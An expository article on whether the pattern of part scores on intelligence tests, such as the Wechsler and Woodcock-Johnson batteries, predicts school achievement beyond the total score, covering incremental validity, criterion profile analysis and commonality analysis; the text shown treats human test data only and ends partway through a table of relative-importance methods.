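# Whether the Shape of a Cognitive Profile Predicts Outcomes Beyond General Ability, in People and in AI Models

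## What a profile is and how its predictive value is tested

A cognitive profile is the pattern of a person's high and low scores across the parts of a mental test. Two children can both have an IQ of 100 even though one has a large vocabulary and works slowly while the other knows few words and works fast. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about what such differences mean. Since 1990 they have mainly debated whether knowing a child's pattern of scores, in addition to the total, improves forecasts of how well the child will read, or of what work they will do as an adult and how well. Researchers now ask the same question about AI models, which developers test on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and leaderboards often rank by one overall index. The terms and calculations for both people and models come from psychology.

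### What an intelligence test yields

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, one of the most widely used intelligence tests, consists of short tasks called subtests. For example, the child explains what words mean, copies a design with coloured blocks, repeats strings of digits or fills in symbols against the clock. The fifth edition, from 2014, has ten primary subtests. Each pair of subtests gives one of five index scores, which are meant to measure verbal comprehension, visual-spatial skill, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. Seven of the ten subtests also count towards a total score, the Full Scale IQ. The publisher scales the index scores and the IQ so that the average for a child's age is 100 and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

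In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Nearly all mental tests also correlate positively with one another, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions, typically yields a single dimension that accounts for most of the variance the tests share. This dimension is called the general factor, or g. Some tests, such as two tests of word knowledge, correlate more closely than g alone would explain, so most current models place broad abilities in a layer below g.

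Nobody observes g directly. A total score measures it imperfectly because the score also reflects broad abilities, skills specific to single subtests, and measurement error. Researchers disagree about whether g corresponds to anything in the brain or only summarises correlations between test scores, but the question about prediction does not depend on the answer.

### Level, scatter and shape

The usual terms for describing profiles come from *Assessing similarity between profiles* (Cronbach and Gleser, 1953), which divided a profile into level, scatter and shape. *Person-Target Profiling* (Barrett, 2003) gives the formulas. Level, which Cronbach and Gleser called elevation, is the mean of the scores. Scatter is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations from that mean. Many later researchers use the standard deviation instead, which differs only by a constant factor. Shape is what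 remains of each score after subtracting the level and dividing by the scatter.

Index scores of 110, 100 and 90 have a level of 100, a scatter of about 14.1, and a shape of 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Scores of 120, 100 and 80 have the same level and shape but twice the scatter. Scores of 130, 120 and 110 have the original scatter and shape at a higher level. Scores of 90, 100 and 110 have the original level and scatter, but the shape is upside down.

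How similar two profiles are depends on which component is being compared. Barrett compares two twelve-scale profiles that correlate at 0.99, but a correlation ignores level and scatter. An agreement coefficient that is sensitive to both was only 0.35. It rose to 0.79 when he subtracted each profile's level, and to 0.99 when he also divided by the scatter. Cronbach and Gleser had warned that similarity can be judged only on stated dimensions, and that reducing a profile to an index always loses information. The scores must also share a unit. Bulut and Desjardins, in *Profile Analysis of Multivariate Data*, give the example of a mathematics test marked out of 100 and a reading test marked out of 50. Until the scores are rescaled, a drop in the plotted line would reflect only the different maximum marks.

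*Quantification of Profiles* (Davenport and Davison, 2012) uses "pattern" for scatter and shape together, meaning the raw deviations of a person's scores from his or her own mean. In the first example above, the pattern is 10, 0 and −10.

### Profile interpretation up to 1990

Clinicians interpreted patterns of subtest scores before anyone had tested what those patterns could predict. David Rapaport, a psychologist at the Menninger Clinic, published *Diagnostic Psychological Testing* with Merton Gill and Roy Schafer in 1945 and 1946. The book treated unevenness in a patient's subtest scores as evidence about psychiatric illness. David Wechsler, who wrote the tests, also listed the subtest highs and lows he considered typical of conditions such as schizophrenia and brain disease. He proposed an index of mental deterioration that compared subtests on which older adults hold up well with subtests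 on which they decline.

Alan Kaufman gave the practice its modern form in *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R* (1979), a guide to the revised Wechsler scale for children. The examiner starts with the Full Scale IQ and works down to the subtests, comparing each score with the child's own average, not other children's. A subtest score three or more points from that average counts as a strength or weakness, on a scale where most children score between 7 and 13. Kaufman wanted examiners to treat a strength or weakness as a hypothesis rather than a diagnosis, and to check it against classroom observation, school records and other tests. It could also help guide teaching. Much of the later dispute arose because a method for producing hypotheses is harder to refute than one for producing diagnoses.

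In 1990 Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting published a critique titled "Just say no to subtest analysis". Their central objection was that subtracting a child's own average from each subtest score removes most of what the subtests have in common, mainly g, and that this common part is the most reliable and most predictive. They argued that the remaining deviations were too unstable and too weakly related to outcomes to support statements about an individual child.

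The advice had limited effect. In recent surveys, about half of US school psychologists report that they still interpret profiles. Practice has changed in other ways. Benson, Floyd and colleagues found in a 2017 national survey that much of the recent change consisted of psychologists replacing poorly supported tests and practices with better supported ones (*Test use and assessment practices of school psychologists in the United States*, 2019). Training may partly explain why profile interpretation persists, since textbooks commonly assigned in assessment courses teach students to rely mainly on the part scores when interpreting results.

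### Incremental validity

A measure has incremental validity if it improves the prediction of an outcome, called the criterion, beyond what other information already allows. Lee Sechrest proposed the concept in 1963. According to Hunsley and Meyer's 2003 review, *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, he held that a test for practical use must do more than beat chance. It should improve on predictions from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably from simpler and cheaper tests as well. Paul Meehl had also asked that the improved prediction benefit the person tested, for example through better treatment. Profile interpretation faces an unusually strict version of Sechrest's standard, because it must improve on a total score from the same test session.

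Researchers usually use hierarchical regression to test whether part scores improve prediction beyond the total score. A regression finds the weighted combination of predictors that best fits the criterion in a sample of people, and R² is the share of variance in the criterion that the combination accounts for. In the hierarchical version, the researcher enters the total score first and then adds the part scores. The resulting rise in R², written ΔR², is the incremental validity of the part scores. If IQ alone gives an R² of 0.40 for reading scores, and IQ with the index scores gives 0.43, then ΔR² is 0.03.

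R² cannot fall when a researcher adds a predictor in the same sample, so chance alone produces a small rise. In a sample of thousands, a rise too small to matter can still be statistically significant. The order of entry also affects the result, because the predictor entered first is credited with all the explained variance it shares with later predictors. Defenders of profile interpretation object to giving the total score that advantage.

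The steps can also follow Cronbach and Gleser's components. Hunsley and Meyer use a 2000 study by Marley Watkins and Joseph Glutting as their model. Watkins and Glutting predicted reading and mathematics scores from the third edition of the Wechsler children's scale, both in a large group of exceptional students and in a nationally representative sample. They first entered the mean of each child's subtest scores (level), then the standard deviation of those scores (scatter), then a set of scores for how closely the child's profile matched each of several common profiles (shape). Adding scatter did not significantly improve prediction, but adding shape did, though significance is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

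A regression of this kind evaluates scores in an equation. Hunsley and Meyer point out that testing the incremental validity of what a clinician concludes from the scores needs a different experiment. In their example, six medical residents diagnosed thirteen neurology patients from case histories, physical examinations and medical tests. For half of the cases they also received the patient's personality questionnaire profile with an automated interpretation, and their diagnoses were significantly more accurate with it. A defender of Kaufman's method can fairly say that regressions on subtest scores never test the examiner's reasoning. But that reasoning has to draw on information in the scores, and a regression measures how much of that information there is, at least of the kind a weighted sum can capture. Hunsley and Meyer add that research on clinicians' inferences had been rare for twenty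 years, so the defender has had little positive evidence to offer.

### When shape can help: the level-and-pattern identity

In 2002, Mark Davison and Ernest Davenport published algebra showing what a profile must do to add anything to prediction. It is the basis of their method, criterion profile analysis, which Culpepper (2008) summarizes in *Conducting External Profile Analysis with Multiple Regression*. Davison had been sceptical of profiles, and Davison and Kuang (2000) had concluded in *Profile Patterns* that subtest patterns on the intelligence tests then in use were modestly reliable and weakly related to achievement. Earlier techniques sorted people into common profile types without regard to any outcome, so the types would not necessarily predict one. The 2002 method starts from an outcome, the criterion, and finds the profile pattern associated with high scores on it.

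Begin with an ordinary regression on k part scores, where b₀ is the intercept and b₁ to b_k are the weights:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_k x_k

Write each score as the person's mean m plus a deviation, so that x_j = m + d_j. Because m is the mean, the deviations sum to zero. Substituting gives

prediction = b₀ + (sum of b_j) × m + sum of (b_j × d_j)

Now subtract the average weight b̄ from every weight in the last sum. This changes nothing, because it removes b̄ times the sum of the deviations, which is zero. The result is

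prediction = b₀ + (sum of b_j) × m + sum of ((b_j − b̄) × d_j)

The middle part depends only on the person's level, and the last part only on the pattern. This is an identity that holds for any linear regression on any set of scores. The centred weights b_j − b̄ also sum to zero, and they form a profile called the criterion pattern. A person whose highs and lows line up with the criterion pattern gets a higher prediction than their level alone would give, and a person with the opposite pattern gets a lower one.

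Suppose a regression equation predicts a criterion from three abilities, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and an intercept of 10. The weights average 0.3, and subtracting that average from each weight gives the criterion pattern of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The weights sum to 0.9 and every profile in the table has a mean of 100, so the level contributes 90 to each prediction. Adding the intercept gives 100.

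| Scores | Deviations | Contribution of the pattern | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 110, 100, 90 | 10, 0, −10 | +4 | 104 |
| 90, 100, 110 | −10, 0, 10 | −4 | 96 |
| 120, 100, 80 | 20, 0, −20 | +8 | 108 |
| 105, 90, 105 | 5, −10, 5 | 0 | 100 |

If the criterion weighted all three abilities at 0.3, the criterion pattern would be zero throughout and all five people would get a prediction of 100. Shape can therefore help only where the criterion weights the abilities unequally. A hierarchical regression that enters the mean first and the part scores second is in effect a test of whether the weights differ. (With the Full Scale IQ in place of the mean the match is only approximate, since the IQ is not a plain average of the index scores.)

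The profile in the last row has clear scatter but gets the same prediction as a flat one, because its highs and lows do not line up with the criterion pattern. This bears on the popular idea that unevenness is itself informative. In a linear regression, scatter has no effect of its own and only enlarges whatever effect the shape has. Watkins and Glutting entered scatter as a separate predictor, and so tested something the identity does not cover, which is whether children with uneven profiles do better or worse than children with even ones, regardless of which scores are high or low.

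The pattern can be the stronger predictor when the weights differ enough. Davenport and Davison applied the method to the high school mathematics credits of 10,250 American students, counted in eight course categories. The credits accounted for 57.4 per cent of the variance in final-year mathematics scores, with weights from −3.59 for the most elementary courses to 6.28 for advanced ones. Two of the students they describe each earned three credits. One took standard and advanced courses and scored 66 in the final year; the other took a basic, a standard and a unified course (algebra and geometry taught together) and scored 45. These two had already scored 72 and 42 in eighth grade, so the regression alone does not show that the courses caused the gap.

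Culpepper's own example is more lopsided. He predicted eighth-graders' scores on the 2005 national reading test from 17 questions about reading and writing outside school. Together, the answers explained 24.5 per cent of the variance in scores. The pattern of answers alone explained 24.3 per cent, and the level, meaning how much a student did overall, explained 0.2 per cent. Some habits, such as reading fiction, had positive weights and others, such as reading comic books, had negative ones, so their total predicted scores poorly.

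Ability tests, by contrast, usually relate positively to achievement, and because they also correlate positively with one another (the positive manifold), people differ more in level than in pattern. Suppose the three tests in the example each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5 with one another, and the weights remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The level part of the prediction then has a variance of 121.5 and the pattern part a variance of 9, about 7 per cent of the total, even though the largest weight is five times the smallest. If the three tests together explained half the variance in the criterion, the pattern would add a ΔR² of between 0.03 and 0.04. The pattern's share of the explained variance would be 23 per cent if the tests were uncorrelated and 2 per cent if they correlated at 0.8.

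## Regression studies of school achievement

In the three-ability example above, the pattern of a child's scores raised R² by 0.03 to 0.04. Researchers who used this kind of regression to predict real children's reading, mathematics or language scores have mostly found somewhat larger gains, though still small compared with what the total score explains. They disagree about whether such gains are useful and how much of each gain comes from the shape of the profile.

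### Level, scatter and shape in real scores

In 1992 Rex Kline and colleagues applied Cronbach and Gleser's three components to the revised Wechsler scale for children, the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children and the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet. They found that level was the most useful of the three for predicting achievement. They then published a paper on scatter alone, subtitled "Another cul-de-sac".

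The clearest numbers come from Watkins and Glutting's *Incremental validity of WISC-III profile elevation, scatter, and shape information*, the study Hunsley and Meyer took as their model. Watkins and Glutting analysed the reading and mathematics scores of 1,118 typical pupils and 538 pupils with special educational needs. Level correlated with achievement at 0.72 to 0.75 among the typical pupils, explaining 52 to 56 per cent of the variance, and at 0.36 to 0.61 among the pupils with special educational needs, explaining 13 to 37 per cent. Scatter did not improve the prediction, but shape explained a further 5 to 8 per cent of the variance.

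A ΔR² of 0.05 is modest beside an R² of 0.56, but where level gives only 0.13, it raises the explained variance by more than a third. Watkins and Glutting nevertheless concluded that the accumulated evidence did not support using either scatter or shape to predict academic performance. Their own regressions support that conclusion for scatter, but it is more debatable for shape, because it depends on how large a gain one requires.

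### Deviations from a child's own average

Psychologists call the deviations used in Kaufman's method ipsative scores, and scores that compare a child with other children normative scores. In 1997 McDermott and Glutting tested how much each kind of score could contribute, using two samples from the groups used to standardise the tests. In the first, 640 children had taken the third edition of the Wechsler children's scale and an achievement test, and examiners had rated their behaviour during testing. In the second, 1,250 children had taken the Differential Ability Scales, another intelligence battery, and had been rated on how they went about learning in class.

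Ipsative scores, which are deviations from a person's own average, gave no information beyond the normative subtest scores. This is true of any linear regression that includes every subtest score, because each deviation is a weighted sum of those scores.

A defender of Kaufman can accept this, since an examiner following his method uses the deviations together with the IQ. The more important finding for the dispute is that the normative subtests themselves added little to what a global ability score already explained. This was true for achievement, and also for classroom learning style and behaviour during testing, which might be expected to reflect a child's strengths and weaknesses in ways a reading test would miss.

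A year later Glutting, Konold and colleagues tried a design that did not depend on regression weights. From 1,200 children who had taken the Differential Ability Scales, they picked out 60 with unusual profiles and matched each to a control with the same overall IQ and a similar background. They counted a profile as unusual if it occurred in 5 per cent of children or fewer, and applied this cut-off in three ways, comparing whole profiles with those in the population, individual scores with population norms, and individual scores with the child's own average. With all three methods, the two groups did not differ in their likelihood of special education placement, on three achievement tests or on six teacher ratings of behaviour.

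With 60 children in each group, a comparison of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 8 points on an IQ-type scale, but it could easily miss a difference of 3 points. The design also groups together children whose profiles are unusual in opposite directions. A child with strong verbal scores and weak spatial ones may read better than the matched control, while a child with the reverse profile may read worse, and these differences then cancel out in the group average. Glutting and colleagues tested whether a profile's rarity in itself predicts anything, and apparently, like scatter, it does not.

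### The Woodcock-Johnson batteries

Profile interpretation has a better chance of working with the Woodcock-Johnson tests than with the older Wechsler scales. The Woodcock-Johnson designers based the tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places broad abilities below g. The tests measure seven of these abilities: comprehension-knowledge (mostly vocabulary and general information), fluid reasoning, working memory, processing speed, auditory processing, long-term retrieval and visual processing. The same publisher supplies a matching achievement battery.

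*Incremental validity of the WJ III COG* (2015) tested the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson cognitive tests on 4,722 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18 from its standardisation sample. The regressions entered the extended total score first and then the seven index scores, which added little to the prediction beyond the total. In a sample that large, seven useless predictors would raise R² by less than 0.001 on average, so chance can hardly produce a visible gain.

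In 2026 the school psychologists Ryan McGill, Gary Canivez and Stefan Dombrowski published a similar analysis of the fourth edition, covering ages 6 to 19. Across 27 regression models, the total score alone gave an R² between 0.27 and 0.71, with a median of 0.49. Adding all seven index scores as a group raised R² by between 0.01 and 0.23, with a median of 0.06. The gain varied with the achievement measure, and the large gains came in oral expression. Fluid reasoning contributed to mathematical problem solving.

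Even the median gain probably overstates what shape contributes. In the fourth edition, the standard total score uses one test for each of the seven abilities, whereas the seven index scores use two tests each. Adding the index scores therefore adds seven more tests as well as information about the pattern, and more tests measure g better. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose tests of different abilities correlate at 0.4, two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.6, and achievement depends on g alone. The average of seven tests then shares about 82 per cent of its variance with g, and the average of fourteen shares about 87.5 per cent. If the first average gives an R² of 0.49, the second gives about 0.52, a gain of 0.03 even though shape has no effect. That is half the median gain that McGill and colleagues found. The actual correlations will differ from these, so 0.03 is only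 a rough guide. The extended total in the 2015 study does not have this problem, because it already includes both tests of every ability.

### When the predictor and the outcome share content

The oral expression score on the fourth edition combines a test in which children name pictures with one in which they repeat sentences. The comprehension-knowledge index includes a test in which children supply synonyms and antonyms. Both scores therefore measure vocabulary, so a regression that predicts oral expression from comprehension-knowledge is partly predicting vocabulary from vocabulary.

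A small amount of algebra shows how quickly shared content inflates ΔR². Suppose a vocabulary test and an outcome test each correlate at 0.7 with g. If they had only g in common, they would correlate at 0.49. Suppose instead that they correlate at 0.79, because both require word knowledge. Someone who knew each child's g exactly could explain 49 per cent of the variance in the outcome. Adding the vocabulary test would raise R² by

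0.30² / 0.51 ≈ 0.18

where 0.30 is the excess correlation and 0.51 is the share of variance in the vocabulary test that g leaves unexplained. If the excess were 0.10 instead, the gain would be only 0.02. Because the excess enters as a square, an outcome with a lot of shared content produces a striking gain and one with a moderate amount produces almost none. That is roughly how the gains in the Woodcock-Johnson models are spread, with a median of 0.06 and a maximum of 0.23.

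Mathematics has a similar overlap. One of the two tests in the fluid reasoning index asks children to find the missing number in a series. The mathematical problem-solving score combines word problems with a test in which children find the missing number in a grid. Most psychologists believe that fluid reasoning helps with mathematics, and they may well be right, but the two missing-number tests would correlate even if it did not. Fluid reasoning also correlates so highly with g that analysts often struggle to separate the two.

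The overlap counts against reading the oral expression result as evidence that a cognitive ability predicts a separate school skill, and critics of profile interpretation sometimes treat it as disqualifying. But the total score also contains a vocabulary test, so some of the predictive power that critics credit to the total comes from the same overlap. Defenders can also argue that overlap does not make a forecast worse. A child who knows few words will have trouble understanding texts, whether vocabulary counts as an ability or as something the child has learned. Sechrest's requirement that a test improve on simpler and cheaper information is harder to meet here, because a school can test oral expression directly and can use a child's current reading to predict next year's. The part score is worth using only if it improves on those measures, and few regressions include them.

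### Pooling the studies

Textbook advice about which abilities to assess for a reading or mathematics difficulty has drawn heavily on reviews that listed which abilities were related to which school subjects. Those reviews did not estimate how strong the relations were. Brian Zaboski, John Kranzler and Nicholas Gage estimated their strength in a 2018 meta-analysis, which pooled results across studies. Across all achievement areas and ages, g explained an average of 54 per cent of the variance, more than all the broad abilities combined. Most broad abilities explained less than 10 per cent, and none explained more than 20 per cent. Some of the relations changed with age.

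They recommended interpreting the total score when diagnosing difficulties in reading or mathematics. The only index score they supported was comprehension-knowledge, and only for reading. This ability shares the most content with its criterion, so the overlap objection applies to this exception too. Even so, examiners who want to interpret one part score for a child with reading trouble have better grounds for choosing vocabulary than, say, visual processing.

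### How large a gain matters

Researchers judge the size of ΔR² by several standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same value. Hunsley and Meyer suggested that a gain of about 0.02 to 0.04 is a reasonable contribution for a measure added to others. The shape effect of 0.05 to 0.08 in the Wechsler data and the median of 0.06 for the Woodcock-Johnson both meet that standard. Jacob Cohen, whose labels for effect sizes are the most widely used, divided the gain by the variance that remains unexplained, and called 0.02 small, 0.15 medium and 0.35 large. If a total score explains 0.49 of the variance and the index scores add 0.06, then 0.45 remains unexplained and the ratio is 0.13, just below medium.

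Neither measure describes individual children, so the table translates the gains into points on an achievement test with a standard deviation of 15, starting each time from a total score with an R² of 0.49. The error column gives the standard deviation of the gap between predicted and actual scores. The last column gives the standard deviation of the change in a child's prediction when the part scores are added to the equation.

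| ΔR² | R² with part scores | Error of prediction (points) | Change in a child's prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.52 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.55 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.57 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.23 | 0.72 | 7.9 | 7.2 |

At a gain of 0.06, using the part scores changes the prediction by 3 or 4 points for a typical child and by more than 7 points for about one child in twenty. The prediction is still uncertain by about 10 points either way. The part scores therefore give an examiner very little specific to tell parents about their child, but an administrator ranking thousands of applicants might use them, particularly if they are already on file and available at no extra cost.

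In 2015, Davison, Davenport and colleagues applied criterion profile analysis to subscores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Applicants with the same total score get the same prediction from it, so only their subscores can separate them. Using subscores this way can change who is admitted, so the decision to use them depends on more than accuracy, and the researchers discussed fairness and wider social goals as well as validity. In their simulations, the method's results depended on the sample size, how much of the criterion the subscores explained, and how strongly the subscores correlated, as in the three-ability example.

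### Does an uneven profile invalidate the total?

Many examiners have learned to disregard the total score when the scores that make it up differ widely. In their 2004 guide to the fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman told examiners not to interpret the Full Scale IQ if the highest and lowest index scores were 23 or more points apart. The intuition is that if a child has a verbal score of 125 and a processing speed score of 80, an IQ of around 100 describes neither ability.

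*Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* tested whether an uneven profile changes how IQ predicts achievement, using three samples. Two were linking samples, in which the same children take an intelligence test and an achievement test so that the publisher can relate the scores. One had 412 children who took the third edition of the Wechsler scale, and the other had 136 who took the fourth. The third sample was 460 pupils in special education. The researchers matched children whose index scores differed significantly with children whose scores did not, on IQ, age, gender and ethnicity, and in the special education sample also on type of disability. They then predicted reading and mathematics achievement from IQ, whether the profile was uneven, and the interaction of the two. A significant interaction would have meant that a given difference in IQ corresponded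 to a different difference in achievement for children with uneven profiles. IQ was a significant predictor in every sample, but neither unevenness nor the interaction added significantly to the prediction.

Results for adults are similar. Among 1,211 people referred to a university clinic who took the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale, 616 had significant differences among their index scores and 595 did not. In the uneven group, the general factor still accounted for the largest share of the variance, and the Full Scale IQ still had large effects on achievement. An examiner who discarded the Full Scale IQ whenever the index scores differed significantly would discard it for about half of these clients.

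This refutes the claim that an uneven profile makes the total useless for prediction, but leaves open whether the total is as accurate for each child with an uneven profile. In the earlier example, scores of 120, 100 and 80 gave a prediction 8 points higher than a flat profile with the same average, and the same scores in reverse order would give one 8 points lower. Across a group with a mixture of profiles, those errors cancel, so the relation between IQ and achievement looks the same as in everyone else even though the individual errors are larger. An interaction term tests whether the slope of the line differs between groups, not how far children fall from the line. Researchers would have to compare the size of the errors to find out whether the total is less accurate when the profile is uneven.

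An IQ of 100 is a poor description of the child with scores of 125 and 80, because a teacher could not infer the child's large vocabulary or slow work from it. But a score that describes a person badly can still predict an outcome well if the outcome depends on all the abilities the score combines.

### Pupils of high ability

Shape might help more in groups whose abilities the total score summarizes less well. Spearman suggested in the 1920s that g matters less among more able people, an idea now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One common explanation is that a weakness in some basic mental process lowers all of a person's scores, while people without such a weakness differ more according to their particular talents and interests. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that subtests correlated about twice as strongly in the lowest IQ groups as in the highest. When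 subtests correlate less, as in the three-ability example, shape can explain more.

In 2020, Moritz Breit and Franzis Preckel tested whether specific abilities improve predictions of school achievement beyond general intelligence. In a sample of 1,371 pupils, specific abilities helped mainly in the group with high IQs. This fits Spearman's hypothesis, but one would also expect it for a statistical reason: pupils selected for high IQ have similar IQs, so general intelligence is a weaker predictor within that group.

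The three-ability example shows the size of this effect. In the whole population, the level gives an R² of 0.47 and the pattern adds 0.03. Among people whose average score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, roughly the top sixth, the variance in level is only a fifth as large, while the variance in pattern is unchanged. In this group, the level gives an R² of 0.15 and the pattern adds 0.055. The correlations in the underlying population are the same, so selecting people by their average score is enough to lower the level's R² and raise the pattern's contribution.

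Range restriction and Spearman's hypothesis make different predictions about low scorers. Restricting the range has the same effect on the bottom sixth as on the top sixth, so the profile's shape should gain as much predictive value relative to the total score among low scorers as among high scorers. Under Spearman's hypothesis, it should gain less among low scorers. Comparing a high group with the whole population cannot distinguish the two explanations, and comparing it with an average group that has a wider or narrower range of scores gives results that are hard to interpret. The cause may not matter much to a school choosing among gifted applicants, though. When every applicant has a high total, the total distinguishes less between them, so the profile's shape is relatively more useful.

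### Same-day prediction

Most of these studies "predict" achievement only in the statistical sense. Their linking and standardisation samples come from publishers who gave the same children ability and achievement tests at about the same time. A child who was tired or anxious during one test was probably tired or anxious during the other, which raises the correlation between them. Schooling also affects both sets of scores. Children learn vocabulary from reading, so a vocabulary score may reflect past reading as much as it predicts future reading. When McGill and colleagues or Watkins and Glutting report that ability scores explain achievement, their results don't show which came first.

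A true forecast would use a profile measured at one age to predict achievement several years later, ideally controlling for the child's earlier achievement. Ian Deary and colleagues came close to this for general intelligence in a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, who took an ability battery at 11 and national examinations at 16. General intelligence at 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of examination performance at 16. General intelligence accounted for about 59 per cent of the variance in mathematics results, 48 per cent in English and 18 per cent in art and design.

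A delay between cognitive testing and the measurement of achievement is more of a problem for predictions from profile shape than for predictions from overall level. A difference between two scores contains the measurement error of both, so a child's relative strengths and weaknesses change more from one testing to the next than the child's total score does. A profile that adds 0.06 to R² when achievement is measured on the day of testing would probably add less five years later, unless the abilities involved become more important as schoolwork becomes more specialised.

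## Which score gets the credit for shared variance

The hierarchical regressions in the last section entered the total score, or the average of the part scores, before the part scores themselves. This order credited the first score entered with all the variance in outcomes that it and the part scores both explain. Defenders of profile interpretation consider this the main flaw in the evidence against their view.

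### Two orders, one equation

Suppose a total score correlates at 0.70 with reading achievement, a verbal index score correlates at 0.60 with it, and the total and the index correlate at 0.80 with each other. The total alone explains 0.70², or 49 per cent, of the variance in reading. With both scores in the equation,

R² = (0.70² + 0.60² − 2 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.494

so the index adds 0.4 percentage points. If the researcher enters the index first, it explains 36 per cent and the total adds 13.4 points. A critic could report the first analysis and call the index almost worthless, while a defender could report the second and point out that the index explains more than a third of the variance.

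Both have fitted the same equation. In standard-deviation units it is

predicted reading = 0.61 × total + 0.11 × index

and it gives each child the same prediction whichever score went in first. Among children with the same total, the index score has a standard deviation of 9 points. A child whose index is 9 points higher than expected from the total therefore gets a reading prediction 1 point higher.

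Commonality analysis avoids choosing an order. It counts the variance each predictor adds when entered last as that predictor's unique contribution, and the rest of the explained variance as shared. In this example, 13.4 points are unique to the total, 0.4 are unique to the index, and 35.6 are shared. The shared part is 72 per cent of the variance the two scores explain together, and commonality analysis does not assign it to either score.

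### The case against entering the total first

The American school psychologists Catherine Fiorello and James Hale have made this objection most strongly. In *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002) argued that entering the Full Scale IQ into the equation first leaves little variance for the index scores to explain, because both consist largely of the same subtests. In a 2001 study, they had entered the index scores first, and the IQ then explained little additional variance.

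This reversal is less damaging than it looks. The Full Scale IQ is close to a weighted sum of the four index scores, so a regression that already contains all four can nearly reproduce it. The IQ could therefore add almost nothing when entered last, even if g were the only ability that mattered. Only the usual order, which enters the IQ first, tests whether the pattern of scores improves a forecast. In that order, the index scores add almost nothing if the IQ already weights them in the proportions that best predict the outcome, and a great deal in a case like Culpepper's reading habits.

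Critics of Hale and Fiorello, including the psychologist Joel Schneider in 2008, replied that researchers need a theoretical reason for the order in which they enter scores. The usual reason for entering the total first is a hierarchical theory in which g influences the broad abilities below it. Someone who rejects that theory can reasonably object to the conclusion that verbal ability hardly matters for reading because the index adds only 0.4 points, but 0.4 is still the correct figure for how much the index improves the forecast.

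The critics also answered the complaint about collinearity, which means high correlation between predictors. In a sample of 200 children, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the example's index weight of 0.11 would run from about −0.05 to 0.28. That is 1.7 times as wide as it would be with uncorrelated predictors, so the researcher would know little about the index's separate weight. ΔR² avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the equation divides the shared variance between the predictors.

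### What commonality analysis showed about IQ

Fiorello and Hale also used commonality analysis to ask whether IQ measures a single thing. Fiorello and colleagues studied 873 children with IQs from 80 to 120, drawn from the sample that linked the third Wechsler children's scale to an achievement test. The 707 children with at least one statistically significant difference between index scores formed a variable group, and the other 166 formed a flat group. The criterion was IQ itself, so the analysis measured how the index scores make up IQ, not how well the index scores or IQ predict achievement.

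In the flat group, variance shared by all four index scores accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in IQ, and variance unique to single index scores accounted for 9 per cent. In the variable group, the figures were 2 per cent and 61 per cent. The researchers called the variance shared by all four scores g, and concluded that IQ may not adequately represent global intellectual functioning for about four-fifths of typical children. Small samples of 47 children with learning disabilities and 51 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder resembled the variable group.

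Much of the contrast between the two main groups follows from how the researchers formed them. They sorted children by the size of their score differences, which is enough to produce one group with strongly correlated scores and another with weakly correlated ones. For example, if two index scores correlate at 0.5 among all children, the correlation is 0.88 among children whose two scores lie within 12 points of each other and 0.18 among the rest.

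The part common to all four index scores also greatly understates g when the scores correlate weakly. The table shows the results commonality analysis would give for a total of four equally weighted index scores if a single general factor were the only reason they correlated.

| Correlation between index scores | Share of the total's variance due to g | Four-way common part | Unique to single index scores |
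|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 66% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 3% | 57% |

The first row is close to the results for the flat group, and the last row is close to those for the variable group. A general factor that accounted for half of the differences in the total would show up as 3 per cent, so the 2 per cent in the variable group is not evidence that g is absent. The sorting does not explain the results for the two clinical samples, which were not divided by profile. Index scores may correlate less strongly in those children, although samples of about 50 give rough estimates.

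The dispute continued in the January 2007 issue of *Applied Neuropsychology*. Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities*, repeated the analysis on children with learning disabilities, attention deficits or traumatic brain injuries. They again found little shared variance and concluded that examiners should interpret such children's scores idiographically, by each child's own pattern. In the same issue, *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* reported that IQ predicted achievement regardless of how uneven the profile was. Hale, Fiorello and colleagues (2007) answered the critics with statistical and clinical arguments in *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since one was concerned with what IQ describes and the other with what it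 predicts. Dividing up the variance cannot show whether a child's own pattern helps with diagnosis or treatment.

### Sharing out the credit

Some statisticians prefer to divide the shared variance among the predictors. Wee (2018), in *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths*, describes three measures of relative importance that do this:

- General dominance weights average the gain a predictor brings over every possible combination of the other predictors.
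- Relative weights replace the predictors with uncorrelated variables that resemble them as closely as possible, find how much of the criterion each new variable explains, and then assign those amounts back to the original predictors.
- Pratt's index multiplies each predictor's correlation with the criterion by its standardised regression weight.

Applied to the example of the total and the verbal index, the methods give these results in percentage points of variance explained:

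| Method | Total score | Index score | Left as shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entered first | 49.0 | 0.4 | – |
| Index entered first | 13.4 | 36.0 | – |
| Commonality analysis | 13.4 | 0.4 | 35.6 |
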